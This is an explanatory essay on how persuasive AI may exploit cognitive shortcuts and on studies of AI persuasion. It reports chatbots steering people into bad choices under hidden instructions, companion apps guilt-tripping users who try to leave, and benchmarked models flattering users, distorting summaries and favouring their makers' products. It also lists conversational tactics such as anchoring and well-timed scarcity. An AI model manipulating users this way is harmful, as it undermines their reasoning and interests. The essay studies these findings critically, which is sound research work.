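# Cognitive shortcuts, persuasive AI, and whether people can learn to resist manipulation

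## What cognitive shortcuts are, and when persuasion becomes manipulation

A heuristic, or cognitive shortcut, is a quick rule of thumb that uses little information and usually works, such as assuming that experts are mostly right or that a full restaurant is probably decent. People judge most messages this way, and salespeople, campaigners and swindlers have always made use of it. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that run today's chatbots, now do so too. A chatbot can hold long conversations with a great many people at once and adapt to each reply. Researchers disagree about how such systems change minds and about whether people can learn to resist, for instance through inoculation, which means meeting a weakened form of a manipulation in advance together with its refutation. Both disputes draw on older psychology and depend on how a few terms are defined.

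### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cognitive bias is the systematic error that results when the shortcut doesn't fit the situation. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) begins with an example from eyesight. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they judge it to be, which is sensible because distant things generally look more blurred. But this rule leads them to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

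In their best-known demonstration, the two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though everyone had watched the wheel spin and had no reason to treat its number as information about the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

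Tversky and Kahneman used the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to start from whatever value is at hand and adjust it too little. That value can come from a person's own partial calculation. In one experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only a few multiplications and extrapolated from the result, which was larger for those who started at 8.

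Tversky and Kahneman reported that people with extensive statistical training avoided elementary errors but made similar ones when problems were more intricate and their structure was harder to see.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, dispute the view that shortcuts are defects that people would be better off without. They say researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition made heuristics look faulty by designing virtually every experiment to catch people breaking some law of logic or probability. One of their examples is a baseball player catching a high ball. He fixes his eyes on the ball, runs, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He can ignore the ball's speed, angle and spin, and the wind, which he would need to calculate its path, and still arrive where it comes down.

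Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, a stronger claim than the usual defence of such rules, which is that they save a lot of effort and lose only a little accuracy. For example, someone using the take-the-best rule to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league, and stops at the first clue that tells the cities apart. Across 20 prediction problems like this, the rule used 2.4 clues on average. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method of weighting all the clues, used 7.7 and predicted less accurately because of overfitting. A formula that finds a weight for every clue also fits chance patterns in the data it came from, and those patterns do not recur in new cases.

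They add that most real problems are too complex for anyone to compute the best answer. If they are right, ridding people of their shortcuts is neither possible nor desirable.

The two camps are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Tversky and Kahneman also thought heuristics were generally useful. Gigerenzer and Brighton add the question of where a given rule works and where it fails, which is the question to ask about manipulation. Trusting experts is a good rule as long as most people who sound like experts are experts. A persuader who controls what the listener sees can make that untrue for the listener, who may then reach a wrong conclusion despite reasoning as well as usual.

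### Two routes and seven principles

People do not always rely on shortcuts. According to the science-video publisher JoVE, early research found that expert sources and sound arguments generally persuade better, but later studies found that persuasion sometimes succeeded without either. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain the mixed results. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message that are relevant to the issue. People who do a lot of it take what the model calls the central route, where persuasion depends on the quality of the arguments, while people who do little take the peripheral route, where it depends on simple cues.

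People take the central route only when they are both motivated and able to think the matter through, as Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* stresses. Someone about to buy a house has good reason to study the surveyor's report. But if the report is full of engineering terms, or she has to decide within an hour, she will probably go by the surveyor's manner and the thickness of the document. This is normal, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model* notes that people are often unwilling or unable to think deeply about every decision they face.

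Simply Psychology lists the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, which complicates any study of chatbots. The same long, fact-filled reply may persuade both a reader who weighs the facts and one who only notices how many there are, and the resulting change of mind may be the same.

The most widely used catalogue of cues comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. It long had six principles, and a Paychex interview with him (2021) introduced a seventh, unity, which was new in his latest book. The definitions below follow Brodie (2025), and the examples of the staring crowd and the expert's title come from Nielsen, in *Cialdini’s 7 Influencing Principles*.

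- Reciprocity: people return favours. After a free slice of cheese at the counter, walking away without buying feels rude.
- Commitment and consistency: people stay in line with what they have already done. Someone who has signed a petition finds it harder to refuse the request for money that follows.
- Social proof: people follow others. A crowd stares up at the sky, and a passer-by looks up too.
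- Authority: people defer to experts. On hearing a professor's title, they scrutinise the advice less.
- Liking: people agree more readily with those they like, which is why a friend makes a good host for a sales party.
- Scarcity: people value what is rare. "Only two rooms left at this price" hurries the booking.
- Unity: people favour their own group. A graduate gives to a caller from her old college.

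Cialdini's company, Influence at Work, markets these principles as ethical practices with "No tricks, no schemes", which is sometimes accurate. A doctor who mentions her qualifications before giving advice is using authority, and her patient is right to take them into account, but a fraudster in a white coat is using authority too. So we can't tell from the principle alone whether someone is manipulating.

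### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a scheme for sorting such cases. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls outside persuasion, as does exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the scheme and also sets nudging apart. The table applies the terms to one invented case, a doctor who wants a patient to take a cholesterol drug.

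| Form of influence | How it works | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts and sound reasons, with open aims | Explains what the drug would do for someone with his results |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases or misrepresents information, and so weakens the person's reasoning | Plays on his guilt towards his children until he stops asking questions |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tells him there are no side effects, knowing that there are |
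| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the options | Threatens to drop him as a patient if he refuses |
| Nudging | Changes how the options present themselves | Makes the prescription the default, so that he has to opt out |

El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and it does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade users' decision-making. Without the third condition, even a doctor who mentioned her qualifications could count as manipulative. All three conditions concern what an output is likely to do, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot has intentions. Akbulut and colleagues are less careful in their restatement, where the manipulator circumvents reasoning "deliberately",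 which makes intentions relevant again.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word more broadly, so in their sense, a report that a chatbot "persuaded" people could mean either that it gave them such reasons or that it manipulated them.

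The scheme also distinguishes outcome harm, which people suffer as a result of being persuaded, from process harm, which the method of persuasion does to their autonomy or capacity to reason. On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that gives someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always does process harm, even when the outcome is good. Philosophers call it a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

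The distinction is useful in practice because developers can examine how a model argues before they release it, while outcomes are hard to foresee and differ from person to person. For example, advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Even when the facts of a case are clear, it can be hard to judge whether it involves manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses a surgeon who thinks that a patient should have an operation and describes it as having a 90% survival rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear this than when they hear of a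 10% fatality rate, which raises the question of whether she has manipulated the patient.

The surgeon has given her patient a true and relevant fact, which looks like rational persuasion, but she has also chosen the wording for its effect on a known bias. Akbulut and colleagues might classify this as nudging, and therefore not as manipulation, but El-Sayed and colleagues include such framing, along with defaults and anchoring, among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. Even if she gives both, one comes first. The encyclopedia's reply is that a passenger in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not seem to excuse every deliberate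 use of it. Still, the analogy does not show that the surgeon did anything wrong, and philosophers have reached no consensus on which nudges manipulate.

A popular alternative defines manipulation as hidden influence, which would probably make the surgeon manipulative. That definition has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which are standard examples of manipulation but are easy to notice.

### How experiments measure influence

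Experimenters mostly set this question aside and measure how much people's ratings change. Participants rate a statement or an option, commonly from 0 to 100, then read a message or talk with a chatbot, then rate it again. The difference between the two ratings is the belief shift. The shift alone proves little, because ratings also change when people merely think about a topic or read anything about it, so experimenters compare it with the shift in a control group. If the average rating rose from 40 to 52 among people who talked with a chatbot and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the estimated effect of the conversation would be 9 points.

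Simon likens a shift of 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points may mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed put. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model was arguing for, and how many came to hold their existing view more strongly.

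Counts of people need a different unit. If 30% of the chatbot group and 20% of the control group sign a petition, the difference is 10 percentage points. It can also be reported as a 50% increase, or as an odds ratio of about 1.7 (odds of 30 to 70 against 20 to 80). All three describe the same result, but it sounds larger or smaller depending on which one is reported.

The control group's task matters just as much. Akbulut and colleagues tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and had the control group flip over information cards, which were also one-sided. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading, which is a stricter test than comparing it with no material at all.

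Participants lose nothing by giving a rating, so some experiments add a choice that costs money. This choice measures compliance, meaning whether people act on the system's recommendation, which can differ from whether they believe it. In the policy part of the same study, participants could donate some or all of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) to an organisation that campaigned for the view they had ended up with. In the finance part, they could stake a bonus on the investment plan they had settled on, and in the health part, they could trade it for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers disclosed afterwards. Experimenters cannot ethically do people real harm, so they use a small, apparent loss in place of a large one. It is unclear how well choices about a few dollars on a survey platform predict what people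 would do with their savings.

A person may give up the bonus because they were given a good reason or because they were frightened, so ratings and money cannot be used to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured the process separately. They had a second language model search the conversations on public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. How often the persuading model used these cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

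## The view that machines can learn to exploit human shortcuts

People worry that machines will exploit cognitive shortcuts because the resulting errors are predictable. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, even a number from a wheel of fortune pulled people's estimates towards it. A salesman who names a high price first uses the same effect, without needing to know why people adjust too little from a starting number.

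Human shortcuts are regular enough that a machine can in principle learn to exploit them from examples. Suppose an online shop's software words its messages in different ways, records who buys, and sends more of the messages that sold best. It may soon be warning customers that stocks are low, though nobody programmed the scarcity principle into it. It needs no theory of why scarcity sells, only a way to vary its messages and a record of the responses. Human swindlers also learn by trial and error, but they meet a few hundred victims in a lifetime, while a popular chatbot has millions of conversations a day.

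A company can make a chatbot manipulative without intending to. If it trains the chatbot to increase sales or minutes of use, and manipulation increases them, the training will tend to produce manipulation. Models that learn from users' approval, for instance, tend to flatter users.

People who manipulate for a living have long thought in these terms. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter on a website about manipulative interfaces, quotes Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. To hack a person's mind, he wrote, "you need to identify cognitive biases and then exploit them". The newer claim is that a machine can both find the biases and exploit them by itself.

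### A machine trained against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested that claim. Training a machine directly on people would have taken far too long, because it needs a huge number of practice rounds and people are slow. So they first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict a player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second system, the "adversary", against this artificial player. The adversary scored whenever the artificial player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they let the trained adversary run the game for real people.

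In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each round, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not reward one square more often than the other. The 157 people who played against it still chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

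Simulated games suggest how it did this. The adversary put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. One simulated player tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square in the next round, when the player would miss it. These tricks depended on how people in particular learn. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target only 58% of the time.

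The second game tested attention. Players saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind. Here the adversary received no information about the individual player and controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It placed more of them towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order.

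In the third game, which was about trust, players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could hand some of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the player handed over, and the trustee chose how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings gave back large shares at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and gave back nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that returned random amounts. The researchers also trained a version to even out the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also be used for good.

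The experiments are good evidence that a machine can find regularities in human choice and use them on new people without being told what they are. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the adversary used no language and controlled the rewards, which a chatbot usually can't do. Dezfouli and colleagues regard its strategies as generalised versions of the familiar biases, but leave the exact relationship to future research. The players also had little reason to be on their guard, since they earned 40 cents for taking part and, in two of the games, a cent for each smiling face or unit of money.

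### What conversation adds

A chatbot has to persuade through language, where it can use the familiar cognitive shortcuts. Sales websites already use most of them, but a web page cannot detect whether a visitor is bored, suspicious or nearly convinced. People reveal this in conversation, and a chatbot can adjust its next message in response.

One such shortcut is deferring to authority. A chatbot sounds like an expert on any subject because it writes fluently, uses the right technical terms and rarely hesitates. A reader who doubts a page bearing a professor's title has nobody to ask, whereas a user who questions a chatbot will get more technical detail in reply. That detail makes the chatbot sound even more expert, whether or not it is true, and few users can check it.

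Salespeople normally need time and attention to get a customer to like them, and they have to ration both. A page can be pleasant, but it can't respond to each reader individually. A chatbot can thank a user for a thoughtful question, express enthusiasm for her gardening and ask about the dog she mentioned last week, at any hour and for as long as she wants.

To use social proof, the chatbot only has to say that most people in the user's situation choose a certain plan. Websites make such claims with ratings and reviews, which visitors can read and compare. A chatbot often makes the claim without linking to anything, and it can choose a comparison group to suit the user, such as other nurses on night shifts or other first-time parents.

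Appeals to scarcity depend on timing. A countdown on a website runs for everyone, and regular customers learn to ignore it, but a chatbot can wait to mention a deadline until the user says he wants more time to decide.

Conversation is best suited to exploiting commitment and consistency, because these shortcuts work through a sequence of steps. For example, a woman asks a chatbot about home insurance. It asks what worries her most, and she says burglary. It asks whether she would want a quick payout, and she says yes. When it then recommends the expensive policy, it can use her own words to present this as what she has already said she wants, which a fixed page of text could not do without knowing her answers.

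Anchoring requires only that a person encounters a number before making an estimate. Shoppers know that the seller chose the crossed-out price on a page. But a chatbot can mention in passing what people usually pay, long before anyone discusses a price, and then adjust its next figure to the user's reaction.

Emotional appeals are not shortcuts in quite the same sense, but they also let people decide without weighing reasons. People confess a good deal to chatbots, so a chatbot can express disappointment or concern about something the user has just told it, whereas a charity's page can show the same sad child to everyone.

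Much of this is reasoning about what chatbots could do. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare several of the appeals. They gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with advice from a language model. Some of the advice invoked experts, created urgency, claimed that most people agreed or appealed to the common good, while neutral versions had similar content without the pressure. They scored people's reactions on an index from 0 to 1. Appeals to authority scored highest at 0.58, followed by urgency at 0.53, majority opinion at 0.49 and the common good at 0.46. Neutral advice scored 0.22. More intense versions of each appeal scored higher than mild ones.

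It would be unwise to rely on this ranking. The participants were recruited from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, their average age was under 29, and a third had studied computer science. The researchers devised the index themselves by combining compliance, trust and emotional reaction. They don't explain how they weighted the three or report compliance separately, so readers can't tell how many more people followed the manipulative advice than the neutral advice. They also give two figures, 0.71 and 0.90, for the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and the index. The results are consistent with authority having the strongest effect, but they don't prove it.

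### Advisers with a hidden aim

A more informative experiment tested whether a chatbot could talk people into bad decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary problems each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

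Each problem had four options, one of which was clearly the best for the person described. For purchases, the bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that went over budget with features the buyer didn't need, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees. For emotional problems, the bad options were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself.

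Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Every chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The second agent was instructed to secretly steer the user towards one particular bad option, and the third was given the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table gives the share of cases in which people changed their preference for the worse or for the better.

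| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden aim. The difference remains large.)

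So the agent with the list of tactics did no better than the agent without it. The ratings were slightly more mixed, as the list seemed to help the agent with purchases but hinder it with emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues conclude that an agent needs only a hidden objective, and no special expertise, to manipulate people.

This goes a little too far, because the agent without the list had more than an aim. Its instructions awarded it points for success and told it to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and the weaknesses that might go with their personality, before it picked a strategy. Like the other two agents, it also had the results of a short personality test. The experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics once someone had told it to manipulate. A model given only a sales target might do worse, but the experiment didn't test one. Still, the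 result fits the expectation that machines will work out how to manipulate people by themselves.

The third agent most often tried to make users feel good, which it did in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It rarely used the tactics people usually warn about. It appealed to urgency in 3% of its replies about purchases and almost none of those about emotional problems, and used guilt trips in 2% and 5% respectively. If this is typical, a manipulative chatbot will more often try to please users than pressure them.

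"For the worse" includes people who moved from one bad option to another, so the figures overstate how many abandoned a good choice. Participants also had no brand names to look up and nobody else to ask. The products were imaginary, the problems were someone else's, and a bad choice had no consequences for participants. People may well defer to a chatbot more when choosing a fitness tracker for a stranger than when making decisions about their own pension.

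### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companies have already put some emotional appeals into products, or at least allowed them there. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when someone wants to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. A farewell tells the company that the user is about to leave, a signal that companies don't get from visitors to a web page.

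The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent one of a set of ordinary farewells. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps and sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the companion sound hurt or dependent, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to behave this way. The count doesn't show whether the other companies designed the behaviour, or whether it came from training for engagement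 or from romantic fiction in the models' training data.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and then left whenever they liked. When the companion replied with a plain "take care", people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was saying it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, which kept people for 98 seconds, during which they sent 3.6 messages. Pretending to grab the user by the arm came second, at 63 seconds.

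Enjoyment was not what kept people in the conversation. Statistical analysis pointed to irritation in general and to curiosity for the "one more thing" tactic, with no detectable effect of guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. When the companion refused to let one participant go, the participant offered to talk again after 8 p.m. Some people seem to have stayed because of manners that evolved for dealing with other people.

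These effects are real but easy to overrate. The plain reply closed the conversation and the others reopened it, so part of the extra time may come from being given something to answer. A friendly question about the user's evening plans might also have kept people talking, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't study people who had been attached to a companion for months. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a relationship, though appeals to guilt might.

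The researchers also showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy one, 74 after the grab, and 43 after the "one more thing", which was no different from neutral. This strengthens the case for concern, because a company that watches its customers' reactions will have reason to drop the crude tactics but not the one that kept people longest.

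### How often ordinary chatbots do it

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models, rather than companion apps, for dark patterns, which are design features or conversational moves that steer users against their own interests. The researchers wrote some test messages by hand and had language models write more in the same style. The resulting 660 messages were designed to provoke six kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers sent each message once to 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and had three of those models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judge all the replies. Judges could therefore favour models from their own company, and the Google judge was indeed more lenient than the other two when Google's models favoured their maker's products.

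The judges found the pattern they were looking for in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The rates differed widely by category. Of the replies relevant to each category, 79% changed the meaning of a text the model was supposed to summarise or rephrase, 77% encouraged a false sense of friendship, and 29% favoured the products of the model's maker. Sycophancy, here meaning slightly dishonest support for the user's opinions, was the rarest pattern, at 13%.

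The test messages were written to elicit manipulation, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often people meet it in ordinary use. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful material such as misinformation, isn't manipulation of the user. A poor summary may also result from a model's limited ability rather than manipulation. Kran and colleagues overreach when they describe some models as explicitly designed to favour their makers' products, since a developer's intent can't be inferred from counts of replies. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't cover current ones.

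The models differed widely. GPT-4 favoured its maker's products in 64% of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1%. Models from the same company tended to have similar overall rates, so how a company trains its models evidently makes a large difference. The benchmark did not measure whether any of these replies influenced anyone.

### From a steered choice to lasting harm

All of these experiments measured small decisions, most of them within an hour. The view also depends on machines being able to cause larger effects, such as people losing their savings or coming to hold beliefs that someone else chose for them, which these experiments did not test.

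The most obvious objection is that the stakes were low. Someone playing for cents has little reason to think hard, and might do so for a year's salary. But extra motivation doesn't remove every bias. Anchoring, for example, was no weaker when Tversky and Kahneman paid for accuracy. Higher stakes probably do change how people go about a decision. Before a large purchase, they compare prices, sleep on it and ask for advice. The experiments didn't allow any of this, so they may exaggerate how much a chatbot can influence someone with other sources of advice. They may be more accurate for someone who has none, or who asks the chatbot about everything.

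How long an effect lasts also matters. A person who spends another 80 seconds with a companion has changed her behaviour, but perhaps none of her beliefs. Sabour and colleagues took their second ratings straight after the conversation and told participants about the deception soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether the new preferences would have lasted. Asif and colleagues followed people for a week, after which appeals to authority scored 0.61 and neutral advice 0.32 on a measure of persistence from 0 to 1. The effect may therefore outlast the conversation, but the measure comes from a model of how influence fades, adapted from epidemiology, and it shares the weaknesses of the rest of the study. Some harms don't require a lasting change of mind, because a person who is misled for only a minute can sign up for a subscription that renews every year.

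People also learn from bad experiences. In the trust game, the adversary could safely keep everything in the tenth round because it was the last. A company that wants customers next year has to be more careful, because a user who feels cheated can go elsewhere. This protection works only if people find out they were misled. Someone who buys a bad mattress knows within a week, but someone steered by a chatbot to the second-best pension fund may never learn that there was a better one.

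The weakest part of the argument may be its claim that persuasion works through shortcuts. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict success in their study of a Google model, and Sabour and colleagues found that a list of psychological tactics added almost nothing. Defenders of the view can reply that the timing of cues matters more than their frequency, or that a capable model uses tactics nobody has listed. These replies may be right, but they make the claim harder to test. For example, an agent that talked someone out of the better fitness tracker may have charmed her, or it may just have given her more to read about the other one.

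## The view that AI persuades mainly by supplying information

Some researchers think chatbots change minds mainly by giving people a lot of relevant information, and that charm and flattery contribute little. In this debate, "information" means claims that can be checked, including false ones.

### Epistemic vigilance

The view draws on an older argument that people are hard to fool. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, with several colleagues, use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people make on what others tell them. They argue that people who believed everything they heard would have been easily exploited by liars, and would have done better to stop listening. Since humans depend on one another for most of what they know, they must have evolved some way of filtering it.

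Listeners check the source of a claim by asking whether the speaker knows the subject and whether she has a reason to mislead them. They also check the claim's plausibility, or how well it fits what they already believe. They usually reject a claim that fits badly unless the speaker gives a reason they find convincing. Mercier has argued on these grounds that propaganda and political advertising achieve much less than people suppose.

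If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, a chatbot should gain little from pressure or charm, and good arguments should move even people who start out opposed. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford therefore treats the models' persuasiveness as good news, since it suggests that even entrenched voters will listen to a reasoned case.

But both checks require information that people may not have. Someone who knows nothing about pension rules can't tell a plausible falsehood about them from the truth. A chatbot is also harder to judge as a source, because it sounds equally expert on every subject and users normally can't see its instructions.

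### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 responses, British adults rated political statements, discussed them with one of 19 language models, and rated them again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay.

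The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models given the basic instruction, which was only to be as persuasive as they could, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws people out about their experiences.

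Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and for 75% among models that the big AI companies had already trained for general use.

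The researchers also tried to make some models more persuasive by training a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and added about 1.2 claims per conversation, which the researchers take as further support for the importance of information. But at 0.3 points per claim, the additional claims would explain only about 0.4 of the 2.3 points. The rest presumably came from making better claims or presenting them better.

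Models were also 41% to 52% more persuasive in dialogue than in a single 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no such advantage in smaller experiments, so the benefit may depend on the model or on how much text it produces.

### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their mind about a policy they have hardly considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change votes with AI dialogues in experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025).

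Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the American part. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then spent about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for one of them. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. People who already agreed with the chatbot hardly changed. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points.

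Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They also mention an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, where the shift again reached double digits. This fits the idea that people check new claims against what they know, because Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and probably knew far less about the measure. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

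Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. This finding is weak evidence on its own because, as Stafford points out, the researchers had instructed the models to make a respectful case based on arguments, and unsurprisingly the models did so. Better evidence is that the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

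### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, a chatbot should be more persuasive than even very skilled people, because it can produce more information in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI models were told to provide information, which was the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

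The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The last group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved people.

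| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them for eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made more claims, but they improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

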